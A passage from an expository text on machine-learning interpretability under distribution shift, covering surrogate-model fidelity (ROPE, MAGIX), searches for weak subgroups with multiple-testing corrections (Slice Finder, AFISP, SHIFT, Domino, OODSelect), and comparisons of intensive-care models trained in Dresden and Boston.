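| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 | 21–23% |
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 15–19% |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 | 12–18% |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0–3% |
| ROPE, one decision set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 | 3–5% |
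| ROPE, several logistic regressions | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 | 1–7% |
| ROPE, several decision sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 | 3–7% |

A small loss of fidelity is little help if fidelity was low to begin with. The single logistic regression lost no fidelity between the two school districts, but it matched the network's answer for only 57% of students in either. LIME lost 16% and ended up at the same 57%. The researchers attribute the low figures to using one simple model to imitate a whole network. Guarding against shifts may also have reduced fidelity somewhat, but the comparison doesn't include an ordinary logistic regression, which would show by how much.

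The version with several decision sets had the highest fidelity in all six places, but it still disagreed with the network for 22% to 29% of people in the second place. Results were similar for boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines, where fidelity fell by less than 5% for every version of ROPE and by 14% to 25% for MUSE.

Another of their experiments is closer to the two-feature problem because it checks whether a surrogate gives weight to the right features. The black box was a logistic regression trained on one state's bail data, and the researchers built the surrogates from the other state's data. The distance between the surrogate's weights and the model's was 2.7 for ROPE, 4.3 for SHAP and 4.4 for LIME. None of these tests measured whether a ROPE surrogate helps a person spot a model that will fail.

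### Adding invented people to the data

Verma and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a table of four borrowers. The two over 25 live in California and the two under 25 live in Texas, so a rule about age reproduces the predictions of a model that uses only the state. Their program, MAGIX, first runs LIME on individual predictions and collects the conditions that mattered, such as "age over 25". A genetic algorithm then combines these conditions into rules. It starts with random combinations, then selects those that score best and mixes pairs of them to form new rules, repeating these two steps for a thousand generations or more.

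A rule's score is its mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much you learn about the model's label from knowing whether a case meets the rule. In one example, the model gives the same label to 1,600 of 2,000 cases. A rule that covers 1,000 cases, 800 of which have that label, is right 80% of the time but scores zero, because 80% of all cases have that label. A rule that covers 600 cases, all with that label, scores 0.118 bits.

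Verma and colleagues tested sets of 20 rules on invented cases, which they generated in two ways. The first method drew each feature separately from its observed values, which breaks the correlations between features. The second drew each feature evenly from its whole range. On the Statlog dataset, MAGIX had a fidelity of 99.6% on real records, but only 81.7% on the first kind of invented case and 33.0% on the second. A plain surrogate tree had lower fidelity on real records (93.9%) but higher fidelity on the invented cases (94.4% and 46.9%). Someone who chose between the two by their fidelity on real records would have picked the one that matched the model less well on the invented cases.

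Their remedy is to add invented cases to the data, label them with the black box and build the rules again. The black box itself doesn't change. This is simpler than ROPE and works with any method for building surrogates, but the results for MAGIX were mixed. The table shows its fidelity before and after the change on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Real records | Features drawn separately | Features drawn evenly |
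|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 78.0% → 74.2% | 76.9% → 82.6% | 71.9% → 89.4% |
| Forest | 70.5% → 77.5% | 44.7% → 46.8% | 26.6% → 41.7% |
| Statlog | 99.6% → 97.4% | 81.7% → 85.4% | 33.0% → 19.3% |
| Abalone | 90.1% → 79.0% | 57.7% → 36.0% | 10.9% → 13.8% |

Across eight datasets, fidelity on invented cases rose in 7 of 16 comparisons and fell in 9, although some of the changes were no larger than the variation between runs. Two more datasets have results identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. The limit of 20 rules may explain some of the losses, since a rule that describes invented cases takes the place of one that describes real cases. The added cases also came from the same generators as the test cases, so even the gains show only that the rules can handle the kinds of shift they were built for.

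MAGIX runs on a digital marketing platform, where marketers at one financial company scan about 300 such rules and switch the model off if any rule contradicts experts or breaks the law. The rules have an average fidelity of 71%. If a rule is based on age when the model uses the state, the marketers can switch off an acceptable model or leave an unacceptable one running.

### People who could not exist

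Both remedies depend on a guess about what will change. A ROPE user decides how many features may change and by how much, and a MAGIX user chooses how to generate cases. The change that matters may be left out if the guess is too narrow, while a guess that is too broad may produce mostly cases describing people who could not exist.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how often adding random noise to census records produces impossible people. The study concerns local surrogates, but global methods can generate data in the same way. With five numerical features, 73% of the generated people broke a physical constraint, usually by having a negative capital gain or capital loss. When both values start at zero, noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 1 − 0.5² = 75% of cases. Noise that preserved the correlations between features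 did no better, but resampling similar real records produced no impossible people.

People who could not exist can dominate a surrogate's fidelity score. Suppose they make up 73% of the sample, and the surrogate agrees with the black box on 95% of them and on 60% of the rest. Its overall fidelity is 0.73 × 95% + 0.27 × 60%, or about 86%, even though it agrees with the black box on only 60% of the people who could exist.

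More realistic data can again make it unclear which features a model uses, as with the mixture of Gaussians used to grow trees. Burger also generated tumours using radius and perimeter, which have a correlation of 0.998 in a breast cancer dataset. Preserving this correlation cut the share of generated tumours in regions with little real data from 66% to 12%, but left few tumours for testing which of the two features a model uses.

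It is therefore better to ask someone who knows the new setting which correlations could break there, and to shift only those features. ROPE's objective allows the user to do this by defining the set of shifts.

### Fidelity can hold while the model fails

Even a surrogate that stays faithful in a new setting doesn't show that the model still works there. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict California house prices, using only the middle 80% of homes by income, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. Fidelity here is R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

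| Homes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity more than halved among the poorest homes, but the network's error barely rose. Among the richest, fidelity held steady while the network's error rose by 79%, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network it imitated. Part of the fidelity drop among the poorest homes may come from the use of R². It measures the surrogate's disagreement with the network relative to the spread of the network's outputs, so it can fall just because those outputs vary less.

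When a simplified model stops matching the original, it can make the original look either worse or better on new inputs than it is. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then compressed the internal values that determine which earlier brackets a model attends to, leaving only four dimensions. The simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket patterns, but on new patterns they often failed where the originals were almost always right. Another simplification, which made the model attend to a single earlier bracket at a time, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting.

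### Using records from the new setting

Fidelity can be measured without outcomes, because it only compares the surrogate's predictions with the model's. A hospital considering a model can run it and its surrogate on the hospital's own past patients. If x₁ and x₂ were unrelated there, the surrogate and the model would disagree on half the patients, and the hospital would know not to trust the explanation. If the surrogate and the model still agreed on nearly every patient, the surrogate would be a good guide to the model's predictions at that hospital, whichever feature the model used. The hospital would still have to judge whether those predictions were right, as Eshbaugh's results show.

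Unlabelled data can also help repair an explanation. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied tools that describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of entries in a learned dictionary. A dictionary learned from one kind of text can fit the model's activity poorly on another, such as financial filings. Their method realigns the dictionary using about 2,000 unlabelled samples of the model's activity on the new text.

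A test of realignment replaced part of a model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, realignment cut the change from 0.047 to 0.001 on prompts designed to provoke false statements. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the change only from 0.065 to 0.060.

A surrogate tree meant to explain a shift may also need a different design. *ShapShift* (2026) uses trees to explain why a model's average prediction differs between two populations. Trees grown with Gini impurity often left so much of the difference unexplained that they were unusable. Trees grown to reduce the unexplained part did moderately better on a credit dataset and much better on a diabetes dataset.

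## Rules that describe where a model makes errors

A surrogate imitates a model's outputs, including its mistakes. If a hospital knows the true outcomes for some patients, it can instead mark each prediction right or wrong and search for rules that predict the mistakes. These rules identify groups for which the model performs badly, unlike the extracted diabetes tree, which identified a group that its model treated differently. They can also use features that are not inputs to the model, such as the hospital ward.

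Suppose a model is wrong for 30% of patients with both anaemia and lung disease and for 8% of everyone else. If these patients make up 5% of admissions, the overall error rate is 0.05 · 30% + 0.95 · 8%, or about 9%. At a hospital where they make up 40%, it would be about 17%, provided the error rate within each group stays the same. A rule that identifies such a group can therefore help predict some failures in a new setting if we count the patients there who match it.

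### Searching a table for weak subgroups

Slice Finder, a program from Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, searches for subgroups, or slices, that a few conditions define, such as "married and over 50". It measures mistakes by log loss, which is −ln(q) for a case in which the model gave the true outcome a probability of q. The loss is 0.69 when q is 50% and 2.3 when q is 10%. Each slice S gets a score that compares its average loss L with that of everyone else:

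effect size = √2 · (L in S − L elsewhere) / √(σ² in S + σ² elsewhere)

where σ is the standard deviation of the individual losses. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.4 and the standard deviations 0.8 and 0.6, the effect size is 0.57. The search has five steps:

1. Run the model on labelled cases, calculate each loss and cut numerical features into ranges.
2. List every slice with a single condition.
3. Keep the slices whose effect size reaches a threshold, such as 0.4, and put the largest slices first.
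4. Test whether each difference in loss could be due to chance, and report the slices that pass.
5. Add another condition to the slices that failed, and repeat from step 3 until there are enough results.

Chung and colleagues tried this on a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The top five slices were:

| Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
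| Married | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of 4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

The first three rows describe almost the same people. They also don't prove that the model has a fault. If about half of married people earn more than $50,000 and few others do, married people's incomes will be harder for any model to predict.

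A simpler method is to fit an ordinary decision tree to the model's mistakes. Each person falls into only one leaf, so the slices can't overlap, and the leaves soon become tiny. Two of the top five slices from the tree for the census data contained only seven and five people.

An exhaustive search can return far too many slices. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, 2024) ran Slice Finder on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. It flagged 748 of 34,716 possible slices, many of which covered much the same patients. Their own method, AFISP, first finds the tenth of patients for whom the model is expected to do worst, given 91 chosen characteristics. It then looks for short rules that separate these patients from the rest. AFISP produced only 13 subgroups. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall, but 0.81 among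 the 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease.

The shorter list is easier to review but may be less complete. When the researchers planted a weak subgroup in simulated data, Slice Finder found it in 95% of trials and AFISP in 83%. Two subgroups in the list of 13 have the same description but contain 310 and 1,468 patients, so at least one description must be wrong or incomplete.

### Rules that look bad by chance

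Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time for every kind of patient, so that there is no weak subgroup to find. The probability that a given group of 25 patients contains 10 or more errors is

P(10 or more) = Σₖ C(25, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00008

where k runs from 10 to 25 and C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of 25. That is 8 in 100,000, but a program that checks 10,000 such groups should expect 0.8 of them:

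| Errors among 25 patients | Probability for one rule | Expected among 10,000 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 0.95% | 95 |
| 10 or more | 0.008% | 0.8 |
| 12 or more | 0.00015% | 0.015 |

If the groups had no patients in common, the chance of at least one false alarm with 10 or more errors would be about 55%. In practice, different rules often cover some of the same patients, so false alarms tend to cluster and can look like several pieces of evidence for the same fault.

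The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of rules. For a risk of 5% and 10,000 rules, each rule needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less, which requires at least 12 errors out of 25. A rule describing a subgroup with a true error rate of 40% would pass only 27% of the time. Subbaswamy and colleagues used Holm's version, which is slightly less strict.

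Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, in which each test uses up some of the acceptable risk of false discoveries and each discovery restores some. The order of the tests matters, so the program starts with simple, large slices, which are more likely to be real discoveries. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, instead resample the cases repeatedly to set limits on the model's performance gaps that hold for many groups at once, even infinitely many. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers another test, which the user can set to flag only groups whose gap exceeds a chosen tolerance.

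### Confirming a rule on fresh cases

A more convincing check is to fix the rule and test it on patients who played no part in the search. If the model made 10 errors in a group of 25 by chance, it should make only two or three on the next 25 patients who fit the rule. Fewer rules also need testing at this stage. With 20 candidates, Bonferroni's correction requires at least eight errors out of 25, and a subgroup with a true error rate of 40% would reach that threshold about 85% of the time. Even for a real subgroup, the error rate in the fresh data is the better estimate, because the search tends to select groups in which the model happened to do badly.

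Analysts who can't collect new cases can set some existing ones aside for testing before they search for rules, although this leaves fewer for the search. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called SHIFT, which looks for subgroups in which a model's accuracy falls when it moves to a new setting. SHIFT learns a candidate subgroup from one part of the data and tests it on the rest.

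Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts unplanned readmission, which they moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the second hospital's patients. If this subgroup was about equally common at both hospitals, it could account for the entire loss, since 0.418 · 15.4 is 6.4.

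SHIFT also looks for the features responsible, and pointed to the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that these visits were counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the count, the changed mix of inputs no longer caused a significant performance drop in any subgroup.

A negative result from SHIFT is less informative. In one simulation, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed in only one subgroup, and the test detected the change just 56% of the time with 8,000 cases from each setting.

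### From misclassified images to a description

Images have no columns from which to build rules. A model that detects collapsed lungs may rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and so miss patients who haven't had one yet. But the data may not record who has a drain. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a network that places images and phrases in the same space, so that an image lies close to words that describe it.

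Domino then sorts the labelled images into slices. It searches for slices that give every image i a high value of the following expression, summed over the slices j:

P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

Here zᵢ is the image's position in the space, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. The images in a slice therefore tend to look alike and to involve the same kind of mistake, and a larger γ gives more weight to the mistake. To describe a slice, Domino subtracts the average position of the slice's most common class from the average position of the slice, then picks the phrase that best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, a slice of misclassified birds might be described only as "bird".

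Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 pairs of a dataset and a model, each with a known weak slice. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. But for ordinary photographs, when the weak slice came from a misleading correlation, as shortcuts do, simply grouping images by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's sorting.

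Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, adapted Domino to chest X-rays and added radiologists' reports and technical records (metadata). To describe a slice, they look for words that are more common in its records than in those of correctly classified X-rays of the same class. They trained classifiers with three kinds of planted fault. The table shows the share of the ten X-rays most typical of a slice that had the planted attribute:

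| Planted fault | Images only | Best combination | All errors, unsorted | Typical words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes and other devices linked to one label | 0.57 | 0.64 (images and metadata) | 0.47 | "tube", "line" |
| Too few side views in training | 0.62 | 0.91 (metadata only) | 0.30 | "lateral" |
| Wrong labels on some frontal views | 0.67 | 0.74 (reports and metadata) | 0.67 | "portable" |

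The 0.91 is unsurprising because the view is recorded in the metadata. "Portable" is a useful clue only to someone who knows that portable machines take frontal X-rays. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because Liu and colleagues allowed up to five slices and reported the one that best matched the planted fault. A hospital looking for an unknown fault would have to investigate every slice.

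Readers can also misinterpret a slice that looks coherent. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that study participants drew different conclusions from the same slice. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a slice, the model didn't necessarily do badly on all images of that kind. If a slice seems to contain photos taken at night, the next step is to test the model on other night photos.

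*CB-SLICE* (2026) favours narrower slices. For example, it separates misclassified blond men who are young from those with rosy cheeks. Narrow slices are easier to describe, but they contain fewer images and there are more of them to test.

### When better models do worse

The methods above look for weaknesses in one model, but a hospital may also have to choose between models. Models that are more accurate where they were built are usually also more accurate in a new setting, and researchers have often taken this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average can hide large groups of cases in which the models that were more accurate where they were built are less accurate in the new setting.

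Their algorithm, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of different models trained on the same data. It records each model's accuracy on held-out data from the original setting, and whether the model is right about each case in the new one. It then selects S of the new cases by minimising

corr(a, b(s)) + λ · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

where a lists the models' original accuracies and b(s) their accuracies on the selected cases, both on a transformed scale. Each sⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how firmly case j is selected, and the second term keeps the total close to S. The researchers used 60% of the models to select cases, 20% to tune the method and the last 20% to measure the result.

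They looked for the largest subset on which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower:

| Task and new setting | New cases | Largest subset | Correlation, all new cases | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Objects, sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| Objects, new photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
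| Wild animals, new camera site | 6,122 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Tumours, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumours, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Toxic comments, other social groups | 52,823 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's announcement, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages are the sizes of these subsets, with the chest X-ray figure rounded down. But a correlation of −0.3 means only that better models tend to do somewhat worse on the subset, so the best model need not become the worst. For the sketches, which supply the 6%, the rank correlation is positive, so the models that originally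 ranked higher still tended to do so on the subset.

The chest X-rays support Ghassemi's claim much better. On a subset of 40,000 X-rays (56% of the total), the rank correlation was −0.98, so the models' order was almost exactly reversed. A hospital that chose the model with the best average performance could have chosen one of the worst for more than half of its X-rays.

Wrong labels may explain part of the effect, because a better model should disagree with a wrong label more often. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this by showing that the correlation was near zero for the most frequently misclassified cases, but nearly every model fails on those cases, so there is little variation to correlate. Even so, wrong labels are unlikely to explain a reversal on 56% of the X-rays.

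The researchers had limited success in describing the subsets. In the chest X-rays, the label "Pleural Other", for less common conditions of the lung's lining, applied to 68% of the selected cases and 61% of all cases. A patient with this label is therefore only about a tenth more likely than average to belong to the subset. The selected cases also differed from the full set in sex, race and use of support devices, but none of this amounts to a rule that a hospital could apply to a new patient.

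For three of the image datasets, language and vision models proposed descriptions of the subsets. "Frost" and "motion blur" are plausible for wildlife cameras, but "extreme weather conditions" is a strange description of sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues call the results inconsistent and note that some patterns that models use may be impossible to put into words. They tested the subsets on new models but not on new cases, and without a rule nobody can tell which new cases belong to a subset.

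### What the labelled data leave out

All these methods need labels, and they can find only subgroups that appear in the labelled data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that performs very badly for patients with HIV. If the test data include few or no such patients, no search will reveal the problem. An error rule derived from the blood-culture hospital's data also cannot describe patients with a culture and normal vital signs, because the hospital has no such patients.

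Error rules also miss patterns that are correct in the setting where the model was built. The pneumonia model predicted a low risk of death for asthma patients, which matched their actual death rate, so there were no unusual errors to find.

Labelled data from the new hospital would help with both problems, but it takes time to collect. If a subgroup makes up 2% of patients, the hospital needs outcomes for about 1,250 patients to have 25 from that subgroup. A global explanation can be used to choose a single group to check in advance. Six errors among 25 patients are then enough to reject a 10% error rate at the 5% level, compared with 12 in a search over 10,000 rules. A group with a true error rate of 40% would have at least six errors 97% of the time.

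## Comparing what models learn in two places

A second model trained on another hospital's patients might expose a pattern like the one with asthma, which a search for errors can't find. If asthma lowers the predicted risk in one model and raises it in the other, asthma patients or their care probably differ between the two hospitals.

A hospital with enough recorded outcomes to train its own model can make this comparison in four steps:

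1. Choose features that both hospitals record, and convert them to the same units.
2. Train the same kind of model separately on each hospital's patients.
3. For each feature, draw the curves from both models on one plot, with histograms of the feature's values at each hospital.
4. Ask people who know the hospitals about any feature whose curves or histograms differ.

Different histograms with matching curves point to covariate shift, and different curves point to concept shift. But curves also vary by chance. To see how much, one can train two models on random halves of one hospital's patients, because any difference between their curves is noise. The comparison of diabetes trees that revealed different cholesterol codes at two providers was small.

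### Intensive care in Dresden and Boston

Bohlen and colleagues studied 25,062 patients from the university hospital in Dresden and 94,458 records from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data. They used 28 routine features, such as heart rate, blood gases and laboratory results, and averaged repeated measurements over 24 hours. They left out medications, treatment choices and reasons for admission, which are more likely to vary between hospitals. This makes the study a fairly easy test, since the models couldn't use obvious shortcuts such as blood-culture orders.

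The models predicted three outcomes: death in intensive care, a stay of at least seven days, and a return to intensive care within 72 hours of leaving. The six types of model had three levels of complexity. Logistic regression and a small decision tree were the simplest. Two additive models, including an explainable boosting machine (EBM), were in the middle, and boosted trees and a neural network were the most complex.

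The researchers measured the cost of a move in two ways. With the signs arranged so that losses are positive, the measures for a model f are

loss of f = AUROC of f at its own hospital − AUROC of f at the new hospital

gap of f = best AUROC of any transferred model at the new hospital − AUROC of f there

The second measure is necessary because a poor model may have little to lose. A model that falls from 0.90 to 0.82 is still a better choice than one that falls from 0.80 to 0.79. The table gives the smallest and largest losses among the six models, in AUROC points (hundredths):

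| Outcome | Move | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Dresden to Boston | 6.45 (logistic regression) | 11.5 (neural network) |
| Death | Boston to Dresden | 6.14 (logistic regression) | 10.15 (neural network) |
| Long stay | Dresden to Boston | 0.8 (logistic regression) | 8.93 (neural network) |
| Long stay | Boston to Dresden | 15.03 (logistic regression) | 20.1 (boosted trees) |
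| Readmission | Dresden to Boston | 1.15 (decision tree) | 9.56 (neural network) |
| Readmission | Boston to Dresden | 4.26 (logistic regression) | 9.17 (boosted trees) |

For deaths, even the smallest losses are well above the average of 3.7 points that Rockenschaub and colleagues found across intensive-care studies.

Logistic regression usually lost the least performance after the move, but it wasn't always the best model there. For deaths, the EBM had the highest AUROC at the new hospital in both directions. Logistic regression was best for long stays, and each of the two was best in one direction for readmission. Neither of the complex models came first after a move, and their advantage at the hospital where they were trained was small. For deaths, boosted trees beat the EBM by 0.5 points in Dresden and 0.9 in Boston.

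The readmission models predicted poorly to begin with, so their performance had little room to fall, although Bohlen and colleagues describe readmission as the outcome that transferred most consistently. The AUROC of the boosted trees from Boston fell from 64.6 to about 55 in Dresden, close to the 50 expected by chance.

Moving a model from Boston gave much worse long-stay results than moving one to Boston. The researchers point out that hospital policy and clinical judgement influence how long a patient stays, so this outcome may transfer worse than death does, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two directions.

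Part of the asymmetry comes from how the study measures loss. The best model trained on local patients had an AUROC of 73.7 in Dresden and 78.4 in Boston. A model moving from Boston to Dresden could therefore lose about 5 points without being any worse than the best local model, and one moving the other way could gain 5. Correcting for this lowers the loss for logistic regression from 15.0 points to about 10.4 when it moves from Boston to Dresden, and raises it from 0.8 to about 5.5 in the other direction. The difference between the two directions falls from about 14 points to about 5.

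### When outside data stop helping

A small hospital often has some outcomes of its own, but not many. Bohlen and colleagues imitated this by training models on between 250 and 16,000 Dresden patients, with and without 55,832 extra patients from Boston. At first the Boston patients helped a great deal. For predicting deaths, they stopped helping at these points:

| Model | Dresden patients | Deaths among them (approx.) |
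|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 29 |
| EBM | 1,250 | 71 |
| Boosted trees | 4,250 | 242 |

The last column uses Dresden's death rate of 5.7%. Surprisingly, data on 29 local deaths could be more useful than data on tens of thousands of patients from elsewhere. Results for the other two outcomes were similar.

Past these points, adding the Boston patients made the models worse, presumably because it pulled the curves towards relations that don't hold in Dresden. Even with 1,250 Dresden patients in a pooled model, 98% of the patients are from Boston. Giving local patients more weight might therefore keep outside data useful at larger local sample sizes, so a hospital shouldn't treat the thresholds as fixed. Still, the thresholds suggest that a hospital with a couple of thousand patients should try a simple model of its own before buying a complex one.

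### Heart rate, inspired oxygen and albumin

To find out why the models lost accuracy, Bohlen and colleagues plotted the curves for predicted risk of death from logistic regression, the EBM and the boosted trees. For the boosted trees, which have no curves of their own, they plotted SHAP values for Dresden patients. These are the six features they discuss:

| Feature | Average, Boston | Average, Dresden | Missing, Boston | Missing, Dresden | Relation with death |
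|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 85.5 | 83.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | Same |
| Carbon dioxide in blood (mmHg) | 41.2 | 40.9 | 52% | 0.3% | Same |
| Coma score (3 is deepest) | 12.2 | 11.6 | 0.2% | 56% | Weaker in Dresden |
| Oxygen in blood (mmHg) | 134.5 | 96.1 | 53% | 0.4% | Much weaker in Dresden |
| Inspired oxygen (% of air breathed) | 54.7 | 30.7 | 46% | 1% | Opposite |
| Albumin (g/dL) | 3.16 | 2.98 | 73% | 29% | Opposite |

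For heart rate, the EBMs from both hospitals put the lowest risk at 70 to 80 beats per minute and a higher risk at either extreme, as established intensive-care scores do. Carbon dioxide follows a similar pattern, with the lowest risk near 40, inside the normal clinical range. A doctor at either hospital could accept the other hospital's curves for both measurements.

Inspired oxygen is the share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes, which staff can raise with a mask or ventilator. Dresden appears to record patients without a ventilator as breathing 21% oxygen, the level in ordinary air, which makes its average much lower than Boston's. Lower inspired oxygen is associated with a lower risk of death in the Dresden models and a higher risk in the Boston models. The Dresden pattern makes sense if the low values belong to patients who can breathe unaided. A Boston model used in Dresden would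 therefore raise the predicted risk of some of the healthiest patients.

A careful reader in Dresden could have caught this from the Boston curve alone if she knew how her own hospital fills in the oxygen column.

Albumin, a blood protein, is a harder case. Doctors associate low levels with a higher risk of death, and the Boston models learned the same relation. The albumin histograms from the two hospitals also look alike. A reviewer in Dresden who checked the Boston curve against medical knowledge and the inputs for covariate shift would have approved the feature. But the Dresden models learned the opposite relation, which only a comparison using Dresden's own outcomes could show.

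Bohlen and colleagues suspect confounding factors in one of the datasets but don't identify them. Missing data could also contribute. Nearly three quarters of Boston's patients had no albumin measurement, compared with 29% in Dresden, and the researchers filled the gaps with values from similar patients. The two curves may therefore describe quite different groups of patients.

Judging by the paper's table of averages, the two hospitals may also record urea nitrogen differently. Urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, averages 26.3 in Boston and 41.4 in Dresden. But creatinine, which also rises when the kidneys fail, is lower in Dresden (1.07 compared with 1.43). European laboratories usually report urea rather than urea nitrogen, and urea weighs 2.14 times as much as the nitrogen in it. Dividing Dresden's figure by 2.14 gives 19.4, which is below Boston's average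 by almost the same proportion as creatinine. This may be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking with the laboratory before moving a model between the two hospitals.

### What the curves leave unexplained

Inspired oxygen and albumin help to explain why every model lost accuracy, but not why complex models lost more. Logistic regression, the EBM and the boosted trees all learned relations in the same direction, even for the problem features. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that complex models must also use subtle patterns specific to one hospital that these plots don't show. Those patterns may well involve combinations of features, which a plot of one feature at a time can hide. Bohlen and colleagues don't test this, so a hospital can't assume that a complex model will transfer just because two sets of curves match.

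The ranking of the models also comes from a single pair of hospitals. The simpler models transferred significantly better in statistical tests, but the tests used 25 evaluations of each model with overlapping groups of patients. They show that the ranking doesn't depend much on which Dresden and Boston patients the researchers used, but not that it would hold for two other hospitals. The Dresden data also come only from surgical and anaesthetic intensive care, so the effects of country, hospital and type of patient can't be separated.

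Studies with more sites have found similar disagreements between models. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained boosted trees at one American health system and tested them at five others (*Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*). For moderate to severe kidney injury, the AUROC was 0.81 at the first system and between 0.68 and 0.80 at the others. They then retrained the model at each system and compared SHAP values. Creatinine and body mass index had fairly consistent effects across all six systems. Haemoglobin had opposite effects at two systems and no significant effect at the other four. A comparison of only two systems could have missed or exaggerated this disagreement.

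Song and colleagues also found a fault that can be seen without a curve. The second most important feature in the original model was a code for injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. The other five systems recorded the drug under different codes, so this feature was empty in their data.

The same type of model can learn opposite associations at different hospitals, even within one city and health system. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (Ren, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same logistic regression separately at four Boston-area hospitals. Ten extra days in hospital were associated with 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General Hospital and 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's. An anxiety diagnosis was associated with lower odds at Massachusetts General and slightly higher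 odds at McLean Hospital.

But linear models can make hospitals look more different than they are. At McLean, logistic regression found no relation between length of stay and readmission. Length of stay was by far the most important feature at Massachusetts General, yet a random forest trained at McLean ranked Massachusetts General's patients almost as well as that hospital's own forest did. The McLean forest had probably learned a similar curve, which a few extremely long stays at McLean would flatten in a linear model. It is therefore safer to compare models that can fit curves.

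### Rules for where two models disagree

If complex models differ in how they combine features, a tree can show differences that separate curves can't. The simplest approach is to extract a surrogate tree from each model and compare the two, but the trees may ask different questions in a different order, which makes them hard to line up. Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, solve this with a joint surrogate tree, which imitates both models at once. It works as follows:

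1. Run both models on the same cases and record their labels. This step needs no true outcomes.
2. Find the question that best separates the labels of both models together, by minimising the sum of the two impurities (how mixed each model's labels remain after the split).
3. Split the cases and repeat. The two models share every question so far.
4. When one more question, or none, would separate one model's labels perfectly, let the tree fork into a separate branch for each model.
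5. Below each fork, find the cases for which the two branches give different labels. The conditions that define them form a rule for where the models disagree.

In an example with breast tumours, a logistic regression and a random forest share their first question, which is whether one measurement is below 116.05. (Going by the dataset's usual column order, this is the tumour's perimeter.) Above that value, the forest's branch gives every tumour the same label. The logistic regression's branch gives the other label if the perimeter is below 118.85 and a second measurement is below 0.1. The models therefore disagree about tumours with

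116.05 ≤ perimeter < 118.85 and second measurement < 0.1

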